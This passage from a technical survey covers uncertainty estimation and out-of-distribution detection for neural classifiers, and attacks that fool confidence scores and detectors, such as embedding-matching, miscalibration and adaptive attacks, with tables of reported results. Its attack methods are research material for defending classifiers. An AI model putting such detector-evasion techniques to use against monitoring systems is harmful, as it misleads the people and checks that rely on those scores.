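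The table compares the measures for the toy case. The Dempster–Shafer column assumes that the embeddings average zero.

| Embedding | Softmax confidence | Undecided mass (Dempster–Shafer) | Vacuity | Vacuity with every logit lowered by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.91 | 0.018 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| B = (4, 0) | 0.99999 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| C = (0.1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

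By every measure, B has the most evidence, because evidence in these models grows as the embedding moves outward, just as softmax confidence does.

Training a network as evidential from the start doesn't fully solve the problem. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) summarises the criticism that the usual regularised training imposes a fixed uncertainty budget. The resulting scores can rank inputs by epistemic uncertainty, but they don't measure it in absolute terms.

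### The Evidential Transformation Network

Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, convert an ordinary trained network into an evidential one without changing its weights. They first prove that minimising the cross-entropy doesn't determine the total evidence. Their proof compares two sets of logits for an example of class 1:

(0, −t, …, −t)  and  (t, 0, …, 0)

As t grows, the cross-entropy approaches zero for both sets of logits, but the total evidence stays finite for the first and grows without limit for the second. The second set is the first with t added to every logit, so the proposition is another case of the common shift. The proposition assumes that the network can produce any logits, but in practice weight decay greatly restricts which logits it can produce.

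Their method, ETN for short, adds a small network that takes the embedding as input and outputs a Gamma distribution over a positive scaling factor a. For each value of a, the Dirichlet parameters are

α_k = log(1 + exp(a·s_k)) + b

where b is a learned number, the same for every class. Chun and colleagues avoid a plain exponential because large logits would make it overflow. ETN draws 20 values of a and averages the class probabilities α_k/α_0. Each step keeps the logits in order, so the predicted class never changes. Unlike temperature scaling, the method can use a different scale for each input.

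To train the added network, Chun and colleagues give every labelled example a target Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 10,000 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. They also use a prior that favours scaling factors well above 1. The target doesn't depend on whether an image is typical or strange, and the training data contain no OOD inputs. The added network can therefore learn to lower the evidence where the classifier tends to be wrong, but it is not directly trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

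The training sets were small, with 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. For language models, Chun and colleagues used the validation sets of two collections of multiple-choice questions, RACE (reading comprehension) and OBQA (elementary science). The OOD inputs for these models were questions on other subjects, such as mathematics and computer science. The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection, averaged over the OOD datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B as the language model. ETN's score is its largest class probability. MC dropout averages 20 runs of the network, each with random parts switched off. For MC dropout and Laplace, the table shows the better result from two scores, the largest probability and a measure of disagreement between the samples.

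| Familiar data | Mahalanobis | ODIN | Laplace | MC dropout | ETN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.567 | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.771 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet | 0.775 | 0.721 | 0.816 | 0.649 | 0.799 |
| RACE | 0.544 | 0.497 | 0.534 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| OBQA | 0.544 | 0.501 | 0.474 | 0.820 | 0.834 or 0.871 |

Two of the paper's tables disagree about the last figure. ETN was the only method that ranked first or second in every row, but ODIN was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and Laplace on ImageNet. On RACE, the ordinary softmax confidence of a language model trained further on the same validation data reached 0.870, so ETN gained almost nothing there.

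Many of the competing methods did badly because they retrained large parts of the network on very little data. On ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 46 percent, while ETN kept it at 79.6 percent. Accuracy fell to 2.5 percent with a method from *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (2022), which adds a larger network that also takes inputs from earlier layers. In that paper, a linear version of the method raised the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 from 0.864 to 0.904. The ETN tables don't include the most natural comparison, the softmax confidence or energy of the untouched network.

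Chun and colleagues prefer to measure performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which depends on how common each group is. ETN's AUPR for separating correct from incorrect ImageNet predictions was 88.0 percent, but random scores would get 79.6 percent, the same as the accuracy. Its AUROC on this task was only 0.693. The AUPR given for Laplace, 0.13 percent, can't be right, because with the reported accuracy of 69.8 percent, even ranking every wrong answer above every right one would give about 48 percent.

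The total evidence α_0, which the Dirichlet model adds to softmax, had a lower AUROC than the largest class probability for separating right from wrong answers in all six tests, including two with a second language model. It reached 0.648 on ImageNet, and 0.777 on RACE with Llama, compared with 0.850 for the largest probability. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of their method are mostly empirical, and that current evidential training doesn't guarantee a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty.

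### Attacks on Dirichlet-based models

*Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) describes evidential networks as more robust to attacks because they produce less evidence for adversarial examples. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested this on four kinds of network, all trained from the start to output Dirichlet parameters. EvNet is the evidential network of 2018. PriorNet also trains on OOD images, DDNet learns to imitate an ensemble, and PostNet includes a density model of the training data.

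In one test, PGD altered CIFAR-10 images only to change the predicted label, and the Dirichlet distribution's differential entropy was used to tell them from unaltered images. This entropy is low when the distribution is concentrated. In another test, the attack altered images of house numbers to lower the entropy directly, so that they would pass as familiar. The figures are AUPR in percent. The radius limits the overall size of the perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 amounts to about two of 255 brightness levels per pixel.

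| Model | Detecting label attacks, radius 0.5 | Detecting label attacks, radius 4 | House numbers, no attack | House numbers, radius 0.5 | House numbers, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 42.1 | 31.2 | 81.8 | 23.3 | 18.1 |
| PriorNet | 55.6 | 35.4 | 54.4 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| DDNet | 57.3 | 31.4 | 82.8 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| EvNet | 46.3 | 42.5 | 80.3 | 34.6 | 21.0 |
| Random score | 50 | 50 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
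| Completely reversed ranking | 31 | 31 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The last two rows follow from the sizes of the groups, with equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images in the first test and about 26,000 house numbers to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in the second. At radius 4, PostNet and DDNet were close to a completely reversed ranking, giving nearly all attacked images higher certainty than unaltered ones, although the attack didn't target the uncertainty. Untargeted PGD also lowers the energy, which means more total evidence if α_k = exp(s_k).

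When the attack targeted the uncertainty, a radius of 0.5 was enough to make three of the four models score worse than random guessing. Kopetzki and colleagues then added attacked or noisy images to the training data. This made the models more reliable on either familiar or OOD images, but never equally on both. One version of PriorNet provably kept the correct label, familiar or OOD, under small perturbations for 99.8 percent of the familiar images but for none of the OOD images, which showed house numbers. With a different noise level in the test, it did so for none of the familiar images and all of the house numbers.

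Later work has mostly used networks trained as evidential from the start. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training of such networks can become ineffective, depending on how strongly the loss penalises evidence for wrong classes. Sournac and colleagues instead train against attacks that change the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters as much as possible. If no logarithm changes by more than ρ, the total evidence can change by at most a factor of exp(ρ), and each class probability by at most a factor of exp(2ρ). They report that this method balances accuracy and uncertainty under attack better than earlier forms of adversarial training.

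*Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026) proposes a correction that can be added after training, but it still requires an evidential network. The correction compares the network's predictions for several transformed versions of an image and lowers the evidence if they disagree. Barker and colleagues report that this reduced the share of adversarial inputs the network accepted by up to about 90 percent.

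In *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum* (2026), the same three researchers also test a post-hoc evidential method for ordinary networks on adversarial inputs. They attach a small evidential model to a frozen network and train it to become less certain as they add noise. They report figures of about 80 percent for detecting attacks and 77 percent for OOD inputs. The added model uses selected features from inside the network, so these results don't show how well evidence computed from the last layer alone would perform.

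Neither Denœux nor Chun and colleagues ran adversarial attacks. ImageNet-A, one of the ImageNet test sets for ETN, consists of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, although its full name includes "adversarial". ETN computes both the logits and the distribution of scaling factors from the embedding, so, like the Mahalanobis detector, it is vulnerable to attacks that give an image an embedding typical of the wrong class.

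## How trained embeddings are arranged, and what an attack does to them

Each of the six reinterpretations needs something that the trained weights alone don't determine.

| Reinterpretation | What it assumes | Where the missing part comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class centre | Unfamiliarity grows with distance from a centre, at the same rate for every class and direction | Class means from the training data, and a width set by convention |
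| OpenMax | The logits of each class form one group around their mean | Class means and largest distances from the training data |
| Mahalanobis distance | The embeddings form Gaussian clusters that all have the same shape | Means and covariance from the training data |
| Energy | The common level of the logits carries information about density | Convention, in practice initialisation and weight decay |
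| Last-layer Laplace | The embedding is correct and only the last layer's weights are uncertain | Curvature of the training loss, and a chosen prior |
| Amounts of evidence | The coordinates are independent sources, or the logits count evidence | Convention, or a small network trained on extra labelled data |

Most of these assumptions are about how the embeddings are arranged, which is measurable. Embedding lengths already contradicted the assumption of Gaussian clusters in some networks, but other measurements better support the idea that each class forms one compact group.

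### Neural collapse

If training continues after a network classifies every training example correctly, the embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed this in three network designs on seven standard datasets and called it neural collapse. At the same time, the class means move to the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Each class's weight vector ends up pointing from the centre of the simplex towards the class mean, and the network predicts the class with the nearest mean.

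The simplex arrangement keeps the classes as far apart as possible. If K vectors of length 1 have the same cosine c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c can't be below −1/(K − 1). The class means, measured from their common average, reach this limit. For three classes the limit is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees, so the weight vectors of the toy case already have the collapsed arrangement. For ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

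A simplex for K classes needs K − 1 dimensions. When the embedding space has fewer, the embeddings still collapse, but onto other figures, which *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) describes. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best possible weights for such networks give approximately collapsed embeddings, and that the approximation improves with depth. Training may stop well short of those weights.

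Collapse on the training images doesn't imply collapse on new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the spread of embeddings as their average squared distance from their class mean, divided by the average squared distance of the class means from their centre. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, this ratio collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. They point out that full collapse of test images onto the correct means is impossible in practice, since it would let a network trained on ten examples classify as well as any classifier could. Some of their networks kept a noticeable spread even on the training images. A network trained for less than one pass over its data, as some very large models are, never reaches the phase in which collapse occurs.

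Neural collapse suits the nearest-centre reading best. The theorem of Hess and colleagues does not specify where the centres are, and in a collapsed network the class means are valid centres. Collapse also fits OpenMax's single group per class and the Mahalanobis detector's shared covariance, but the size of that covariance is a problem. If the class means of the toy case coincide with the weight vectors, the softmax corresponds to Gaussian clusters with variance 1, whereas the training embeddings of a collapsed network have almost no variance. A detector that estimates the spread from those embeddings will assign ordinary test images distances that are too large, so its threshold has to be set on images that the network did not train on.

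Collapse gives less support to the energy reading. In the symmetric, fully collapsed case, all training embeddings have the same energy, but the energy keeps falling beyond the class means, where there are no training embeddings. In last-layer Laplace, training embeddings that sit at K points contribute to the curvature in at most K directions, and the prior alone sets the variance in the others. With ten classes and 512 coordinates, an unusual embedding can therefore lower the confidence along at least 502 directions, but the training data don't distinguish between these directions. Collapse doesn't support treating the coordinates as independent sources of evidence, because the class then fixes all of them together.

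Evidence is mixed on whether collapse helps to detect OOD inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) cites experiments in which stronger collapse improved detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites others in which embeddings close to collapse made OOD inputs harder to separate. Tight clusters leave more room for unfamiliar inputs to land outside them, but those inputs may still land inside.

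### Why softmax confidence works as well as it does

On standard image tests, softmax confidence detects OOD inputs with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99, even though it keeps rising in the toy case. Methods designed for the task typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, by Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, attributes softmax confidence's performance to how the weight vectors are arranged and how deep networks filter out unfamiliar features.

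A softmax confidence threshold that accepts 95 percent of the training data flags roughly those embeddings that lie closer to a class boundary than 95 percent of the training data. These embeddings form bands along the boundaries. In the toy case, a threshold of 0.9 flags C, near the origin where the three boundaries meet, but accepts B. A density model would flag anything outside the training clusters, including embeddings far beyond them. Pearce and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the bands are largest when the weight vectors form a regular simplex. The trained networks they measured came close to this, with small biases and weight vectors of similar length with nearly equal angles between them, though the vectors for related classes such as dog breeds were somewhat closer together.

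To test the effect, the researchers froze the last layer of a small network in different arrangements and trained the rest to distinguish three handwritten digits. Accuracy was about 99.5 percent in every case, but only the simplex arrangement and a trainable last layer gave a high AUROC for telling the digits from pictures of clothing.

A favourable arrangement helps only if OOD inputs land in the bands. The layers of a deep network learn to extract features that separate the known classes and to discard the rest. An unfamiliar image tends to contain these features weakly or in odd combinations, so its embedding is usually shorter and less aligned with any weight vector. For weight vectors of length 1 in a simplex, Pearce and colleagues summarise the result as

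confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−|z| · (cos θ + 1/(K − 1))))

where θ is the angle between the embedding and the nearest weight vector. Confidence falls if the embedding gets shorter or turns away. In the toy case, where the weight vectors have length 2, one doubles |z|, and the formula gives exactly 0.91 for A. But it assumes that the embedding has the same cosine, −1/(K − 1), with all the other weight vectors, which is wrong near a boundary. For D = (2, 3.46), on the border between classes 1 and 2, it gives 0.999 instead of 0.5.

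A more exhaustive experiment used digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-or-white pixels. The researchers gave the network 2²⁷, or about 134 million, random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy, but all had digit-like features. The researchers argue that low-dimensional pictures of runaway confidence are misleading because a network with two inputs has almost nothing to filter.

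They also estimated how much different causes contribute to detection failures. They trained 18-layer networks on each of five image datasets, using the other four as OOD data. The average AUROC was 0.884 for the entropy of the softmax probabilities and 0.926 for a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the embeddings. They attributed the 0.042 difference to OOD inputs in regions of high confidence and to familiar images that are ambiguous. They attributed the remaining gap of 0.074 to a perfect score of 1 to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have the same embedding. This is better read as an upper limit on the effect of overlap, because it also includes any failure of the Gaussian mixture to describe the embeddings.

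Fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet nearly eliminated the overlap, with an average AUROC of 1.000 for the density and 0.995 for softmax entropy. The datasets in that test, such as satellite images, pets and flowers, are easy to tell apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that overlap is a general problem for detectors of this kind, because they test whether an input's embedding is unusual rather than whether the input itself is. It adds that only a few coordinates are useful against any given kind of OOD input, and that one usually can't identify them without examples.

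### The best score depends on the network

If scores depend on how the embeddings are arranged, the ranking of the scores should change from network to network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. They used four training datasets and grouped the OOD datasets into near, middle and far, using CLIP to measure their similarity to the training data.

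On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit most consistently performed best for near OOD inputs. Scores based on class means and class boundaries did better for inputs farther from the training data. On the transformer, the best scores were mostly those that measure how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the training data. The two kinds of network also differed greatly in collapse, with a mismatch between weight vectors and class means of 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer, where 0 is perfect alignment. Only the transformer was pretrained, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

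Across training setups, networks with similar measures of collapse tended to rank the scores similarly, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70. This held when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier controlled for how well the networks performed on familiar data. Normalising the embeddings improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93 percent of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61 percent on the transformer, but even then it was rarely among the best scores, except on ImageNet, where it was the best more often than any other score.

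They then used the collapse measures of VGG-13 to choose a shortlist of scores for another convolutional network, ResNet-18, without using any OOD data for ResNet-18. The best score on the shortlist closed 55 to 80 percent of the gap between the strongest single score and the best available result. Much of this gain comes from having about eight scores to choose from, since random shortlists of the same size closed 30 to 61 percent of the gap. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the informed shortlists did about as well as random ones. Measuring the embeddings can therefore help choose a score, but so far mainly among closely related networks.

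### From one corner of the simplex to another

Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse also makes a network more robust. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by attacking collapsed networks. The researchers trained two convolutional designs for 400 epochs, with three runs each, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. They then attacked the training images with PGD. On the CIFAR datasets, the attack took ten steps and changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

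Random noise of similar size hardly affected the simplex, but the attack destroyed it. Embeddings of attacked images with the same true label no longer gathered at a point, and their means no longer lay at the corners of a simplex. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by predicted class instead, the average embedding of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the original mean of that class. They call this "cluster leaping". The result isn't obvious, because the attack only raises the loss for the correct class and doesn't target any other class.

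They also ran a targeted version that pushed every image of one class towards the next class in a fixed order, and it succeeded on all images. The group means again pointed to the corners of the simplex, but their lengths were unequal, and the embeddings within each group were more spread out than before. An attack on the label alone therefore gives the embedding the right direction, but not reliably the right length. This may be why the Mahalanobis distance detected nearly all the ordinary attack images in Borji's experiments.

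Adversarial training, which attacks the training images at each step and trains on the results, gave different results. Once these networks classified all attacked training images correctly, the clean and attacked embeddings both formed simplices, and the two simplices coincided. The attacked embeddings were more spread out, but a classifier that chose the nearest class mean was also robust. These results did not fully carry over to test images, where accuracy under attack stayed below 40 percent and the attacked embeddings formed no simplex.

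A robust network also doesn't need to collapse. TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack, also produces robust networks. Their embeddings, however, had about ten times as much relative spread and did not form a simplex, even late in training. *CÆNL* (2026) therefore treats robustness as something to test separately from the compactness of clean embeddings.

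The attack affected earlier layers of the ordinary networks less. In those layers, clean and attacked images were about equally clustered. Assigning each attacked image to the class with the nearest mean in an early layer was correct about 40 percent of the time, while the full network classified none of them correctly. But the attack was designed to change the final output, so this result doesn't show how accurate early layers would be under an attack that also targeted them.

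### Two images with the same embedding

An attacker can also aim for an embedding instead of a label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and changed the source x to minimise

|f(x) − f(x_guide)|²

where f(x) is the embedding and no pixel may change by more than 10 of 255 levels. On an early ImageNet network with 4,096 embedding coordinates, the attack removed on average 88 percent of the distance between the two embeddings. In a test of 100 pairs, the network never gave the attacked image the source's label, and gave it the guide's label in 95.

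The resulting embeddings looked ordinary. In 71 percent of pairs, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours, and in five other networks the share was 72 to 91 percent. A Gaussian model fitted to the neighbourhood of the guide also described the attacked embeddings well. It described embeddings from attacks on the label poorly, although *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that most of these also land fairly close to the target class. Rozsa and colleagues attacked OpenMax in a similar way, by imitating class means.

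There is a limit here that no improvement of the last layer can remove. Every score in the table at the start of this section is some function g of the embedding, once training is over. If an attacked image x′ has the same embedding as a genuine member x of the wrong class, then

f(x′) = f(x)  implies  g(f(x′)) = g(f(x))

It doesn't matter whether g is a distance, an energy, an averaged probability or an amount of evidence, or how much data went into fitting it.

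In the toy case, suppose the class means equal the weight vectors and each cluster has variance 1. An attack moves the embedding of a class 2 image from the mean of its class, (−1, 1.73), to the mean of class 1, (2, 0). The softmax confidence is then 0.995, the energy −4.00, the Mahalanobis distance 0 and the vacuity 0.05. A genuine class 1 image at (2, 0) has the same values. By symmetry, the attacked image also had these values before the attack, so the attack changed the predicted class but none of the four scores.

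Real attacks rarely match an embedding exactly, and the effect of the mismatch depends on the width of the clusters. If the attack covers 88 percent of the 3.46 units between the two means, it stops 0.42 units short. With variance 1, about 92 percent of class 1 lies farther from the mean than the attacked image does. With variance 0.01, only about one member in 5,600 does, and a distance score would flag the image. Tight clusters therefore require a more precise attack, but a distance score still misses an attack that is precise enough.

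This argument doesn't apply to information from outside the embedding. Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from several layers and found that when the attack targeted a higher layer, the images reconstructed from lower layers still resembled the source. The pixels also still show the source, and a second network can classify them differently. On average, other networks misclassified only 54 percent of the attacked images, and usually not as the guide's class. An attacker who knows about these checks can include them in the objective, as Borji did with an earlier layer, but has to satisfy all of them with one small perturbation.

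The argument also doesn't hold if the attacker can't reach the target embedding. Sabour and colleagues sometimes couldn't reach it with handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless they allowed changes large enough to reveal traces of the guide. In the toy case, the embedding has to move 3.46 units, so the attacker would have to change the image more if the network had a small Lipschitz constant.

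## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty score, and defences against them

Most of the attacks described so far aim to produce a wrong label, and the uncertainty score matters to the attacker only because it might reveal the attack. An attacker can also target the score itself. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that sets its prices using a classifier's confidence about which customers will default. An attacker who distorts that confidence can cost the lender money even if every predicted label stays the same.

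### What an attacker may want

An attacker who wants a wrong label usually also wants it to have high confidence, because many systems pass doubtful cases to a person. An attacker can also leave the label unchanged and alter only the confidence. Raising it makes such a system accept answers that a person should have checked, and lowering it creates unnecessary work. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who makes a medical classifier unsure about every patient, so that needless tests overload the hospital.

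Attackers also target OOD detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena et al., 2024) distinguishes attacks that make an unfamiliar input look familiar from attacks that make a familiar input look unfamiliar. In both cases, the attacker typically follows the gradient of the detector's score rather than that of the classifier's loss.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker knows the whole network and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the output, which may include all the class probabilities or just the predicted label.

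### Changing the confidence but not the label

Ledda and colleagues credit Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) with the first attack on uncertainty. It looks for a small perturbation δ that minimises

γ · p_ŷ(x + δ)

while ŷ, the class originally predicted for x, remains the predicted class. The attacker sets γ to 1 if the prediction is correct and to −1 if it is wrong. Correct answers become doubtful and wrong ones confident, so a system that rejects low-confidence answers becomes more likely to reject correct answers and to accept wrong ones. Anyone who monitors only accuracy will notice nothing. The attacker has to know the true labels, though.

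In the toy case, moving A by slightly less than 0.87 units brings it almost to the border with class 2. Its label doesn't change, but its confidence falls from 0.91 to about 0.45.

Emde and colleagues extended the attack to a family that raises or lowers the probability of either the true or the predicted class. On a 50-layer ImageNet network, perturbations of at most 2 of 255 brightness levels per pixel raised the calibration error from 3.70 to 47.23 percent, without changing any label. (They used bins with equal numbers of predictions.)

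*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) reports the broadest tests. Its underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the two highest probabilities, and its overconfidence attack raises the highest one. The maximum miscalibration attack combines them, making correct predictions underconfident and wrong ones overconfident, as the 2021 attack does. A fourth attack moves each confidence towards a random target, which makes the results look less suspicious.

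The table gives their results on CIFAR-100 for a 50-layer network with 88.1 percent accuracy and a vision transformer with 93.5 percent. The attacker saw the probabilities but not the gradients. On the 50-layer network, most attacks averaged about 70 queries per image.

| Attack | ECE, 50-layer network | Average confidence | ECE, transformer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0.92 | 6.4% | 0.88 |
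| Underconfidence | 54.0% | 0.47 | 57.2% | 0.40 |
| Overconfidence | 12.4% | 1.00 | 4.3% | 0.97 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6% | 0.50 | 61.6% | 0.43 |
| Random confidence | 55.8% | 0.51 | 54.9% | 0.47 |

The attacks worked well even with changes of 0.05 per pixel or less, about 13 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Raising the networks' confidence did little harm because they were usually right, and it even improved the calibration of the transformer, which had been underconfident.

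If a classifier with K classes has accuracy q, the worst possible ECE is 1 − q/K. It occurs when every correct prediction has the minimum confidence of 1/K and every wrong one has confidence 1. For the 50-layer network this is 99.1 percent, far above the 60.6 percent the attack reached. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of attack steps, but their stopping rule probably matters more. The underconfidence attack stops once the two highest probabilities are within 0.01 of each other, when the confidence can still be about one half. If all correct predictions had confidence 0.5 and all wrong ones had confidence 1, the network's ECE would be 56 percent.

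These attacks are also harder to detect than attacks on the label. On CIFAR-100, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.998 for the ordinary black-box attack, 0.902 for the underconfidence version and 0.781 for the overconfidence version. The overconfidence result makes sense because the image keeps its class, so the attack does not have to move its embedding towards another class.

### Corrections fitted on clean data

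Obadinma and colleagues then tested whether corrections and defences reduce the damage from the maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives the ECE in percent for the 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Method | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked | Caltech-101, attacked | Traffic signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
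| Temperature scaling | 3.4 | 64.3 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Splines (a smooth recalibration curve) | 2.0 | 68.1 | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| Compression scaling | 5.1 | 21.8 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| AAA | 3.8 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Adversarial training | 3.5 | 43.1 | 7.9 | 16.0 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 4.8 | 50.4 | 26.4 | 32.4 |

Temperature scaling gave almost no protection. It fits a single temperature, T, on unaltered images, and if an attack has made two logits equal, dividing both by T leaves them equal. Splines worked on two datasets but failed on the third.

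Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for this purpose, moves low confidences into a higher range. It relies on the assumption that an accurate classifier rarely has good reason to be unsure. A low ECE is weak evidence that such a method works. A CIFAR-100 classifier with about 88% accuracy that reported a confidence of 0.88 for every image would have an ECE near zero before and after any label-preserving attack, but its confidence would contain no information about individual images. Compression scaling raises confidence by choosing a suitable temperature, so it works only if the attack stops short of an exact tie, which no temperature can break.

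AAA ("adversarial attack on attackers") changes the logits so that an attacker who follows the scores searches in the wrong direction. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) broke one version of AAA with an attack that reverses direction after a fixed number of steps without progress, which raised the success rate of attacks on the label by more than 35 percent. They didn't attack calibration, but the same method might work against it, so AAA's good results may not hold against an attacker who knows about the defence.

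### Sixteen detectors against ordinary attacks

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post-hoc detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, including softmax confidence, energy, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance, against attacks that were not designed to fool the detector. This is an easier test than one where the attacker also targets the detector. They attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class version of ImageNet, and measured how well each detector separated the attacked images from the originals.

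The experiments used four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, DeepFool, and a masked version of PGD that changes only a small square of the image. The fast gradient sign method and PGD could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels on the CIFAR datasets and 4 on the others. Masked PGD had no limit on how much it could change the pixels in its square. PGD and DeepFool changed the predicted label of nearly every image.

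The table shows five of the detectors. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the Mahalanobis distance minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. FPR95 here is the share of attacked images that the detector accepts as ordinary. The ImageNet figures are for a 50-layer network and the others are for 18-layer networks.

| Score | FPR95, PGD, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, PGD, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, PGD, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, PGD, ImageNet | AUROC, DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, DeepFool, ImageNet |
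|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 99.3% | 0.436 | 0.270 | 0.041 | 0.869 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 99.6% | 0.396 | 0.245 | 0.001 | 0.847 | 0.638 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 64.9% | 0.692 | 0.431 | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 47.8% | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.796 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 49.0% | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.952 | 0.858 | 0.651 |

The energy score almost always rated ImageNet images attacked with PGD as more familiar than the originals, which fits the low energies that PGD produces. DeepFool, by contrast, stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, so softmax confidence was the best of all 16 scores against it on CIFAR-10.

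The two Mahalanobis detectors did best overall, but neither was reliable. On ImageNet, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect at detecting PGD but no better than guessing at detecting DeepFool. Against the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet, the ordinary version had an AUROC of 0.529 and the relative version had 0.733, slightly less than energy. These figures hardly support Lorenz and colleagues' claim that both detectors partly detect this attack.

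Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate because none handles the whole range of attacks. They add that detectors tend to do well on either adversarial or naturally unfamiliar inputs, but rarely on both. Their tests still overstate the detectors' robustness, because none of the attacks was adaptive. Borji's adaptive attack, for example, evaded a Mahalanobis detector completely. Lorenz and colleagues list adaptive attacks as the last of four levels of testing, and they ask new detectors to pass at least the first, a standard set of attacks on the classifier.

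Ledda and colleagues attacked the score on OOD inputs. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes, and perturbed only the unfamiliar ones to lower the entropy of their softmax probabilities. All six networks they tested had been trained to resist attacks on the label. With changes of up to 8 out of 255 levels, the AUROC of the entropy fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five of the networks, and from 0.84 to 0.35 for the sixth. It fell less for handwritten digits, by 0.03 to 0.09.

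All of these experiments used images, so they don't show whether adversarial prompts can manipulate logit-based scores for language models, such as Semantic Energy. An attacker has to change whole tokens in a prompt and can't make the slight adjustments that are possible with pixel values.

### What adversarial training does to confidence

The loss used in adversarial training contains no term for the quality of the confidence, but Ledda and colleagues argue that such training protects the confidence anyway. Their argument concerns two classes, A and B. Let z be the true probability of class A for some input, α the probability that the network gives it, and β the amount by which an attack can lower the probability of the correct class. Adversarial training then minimises

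−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1),  or  α − ½ = (1 − 2β)(z − ½)

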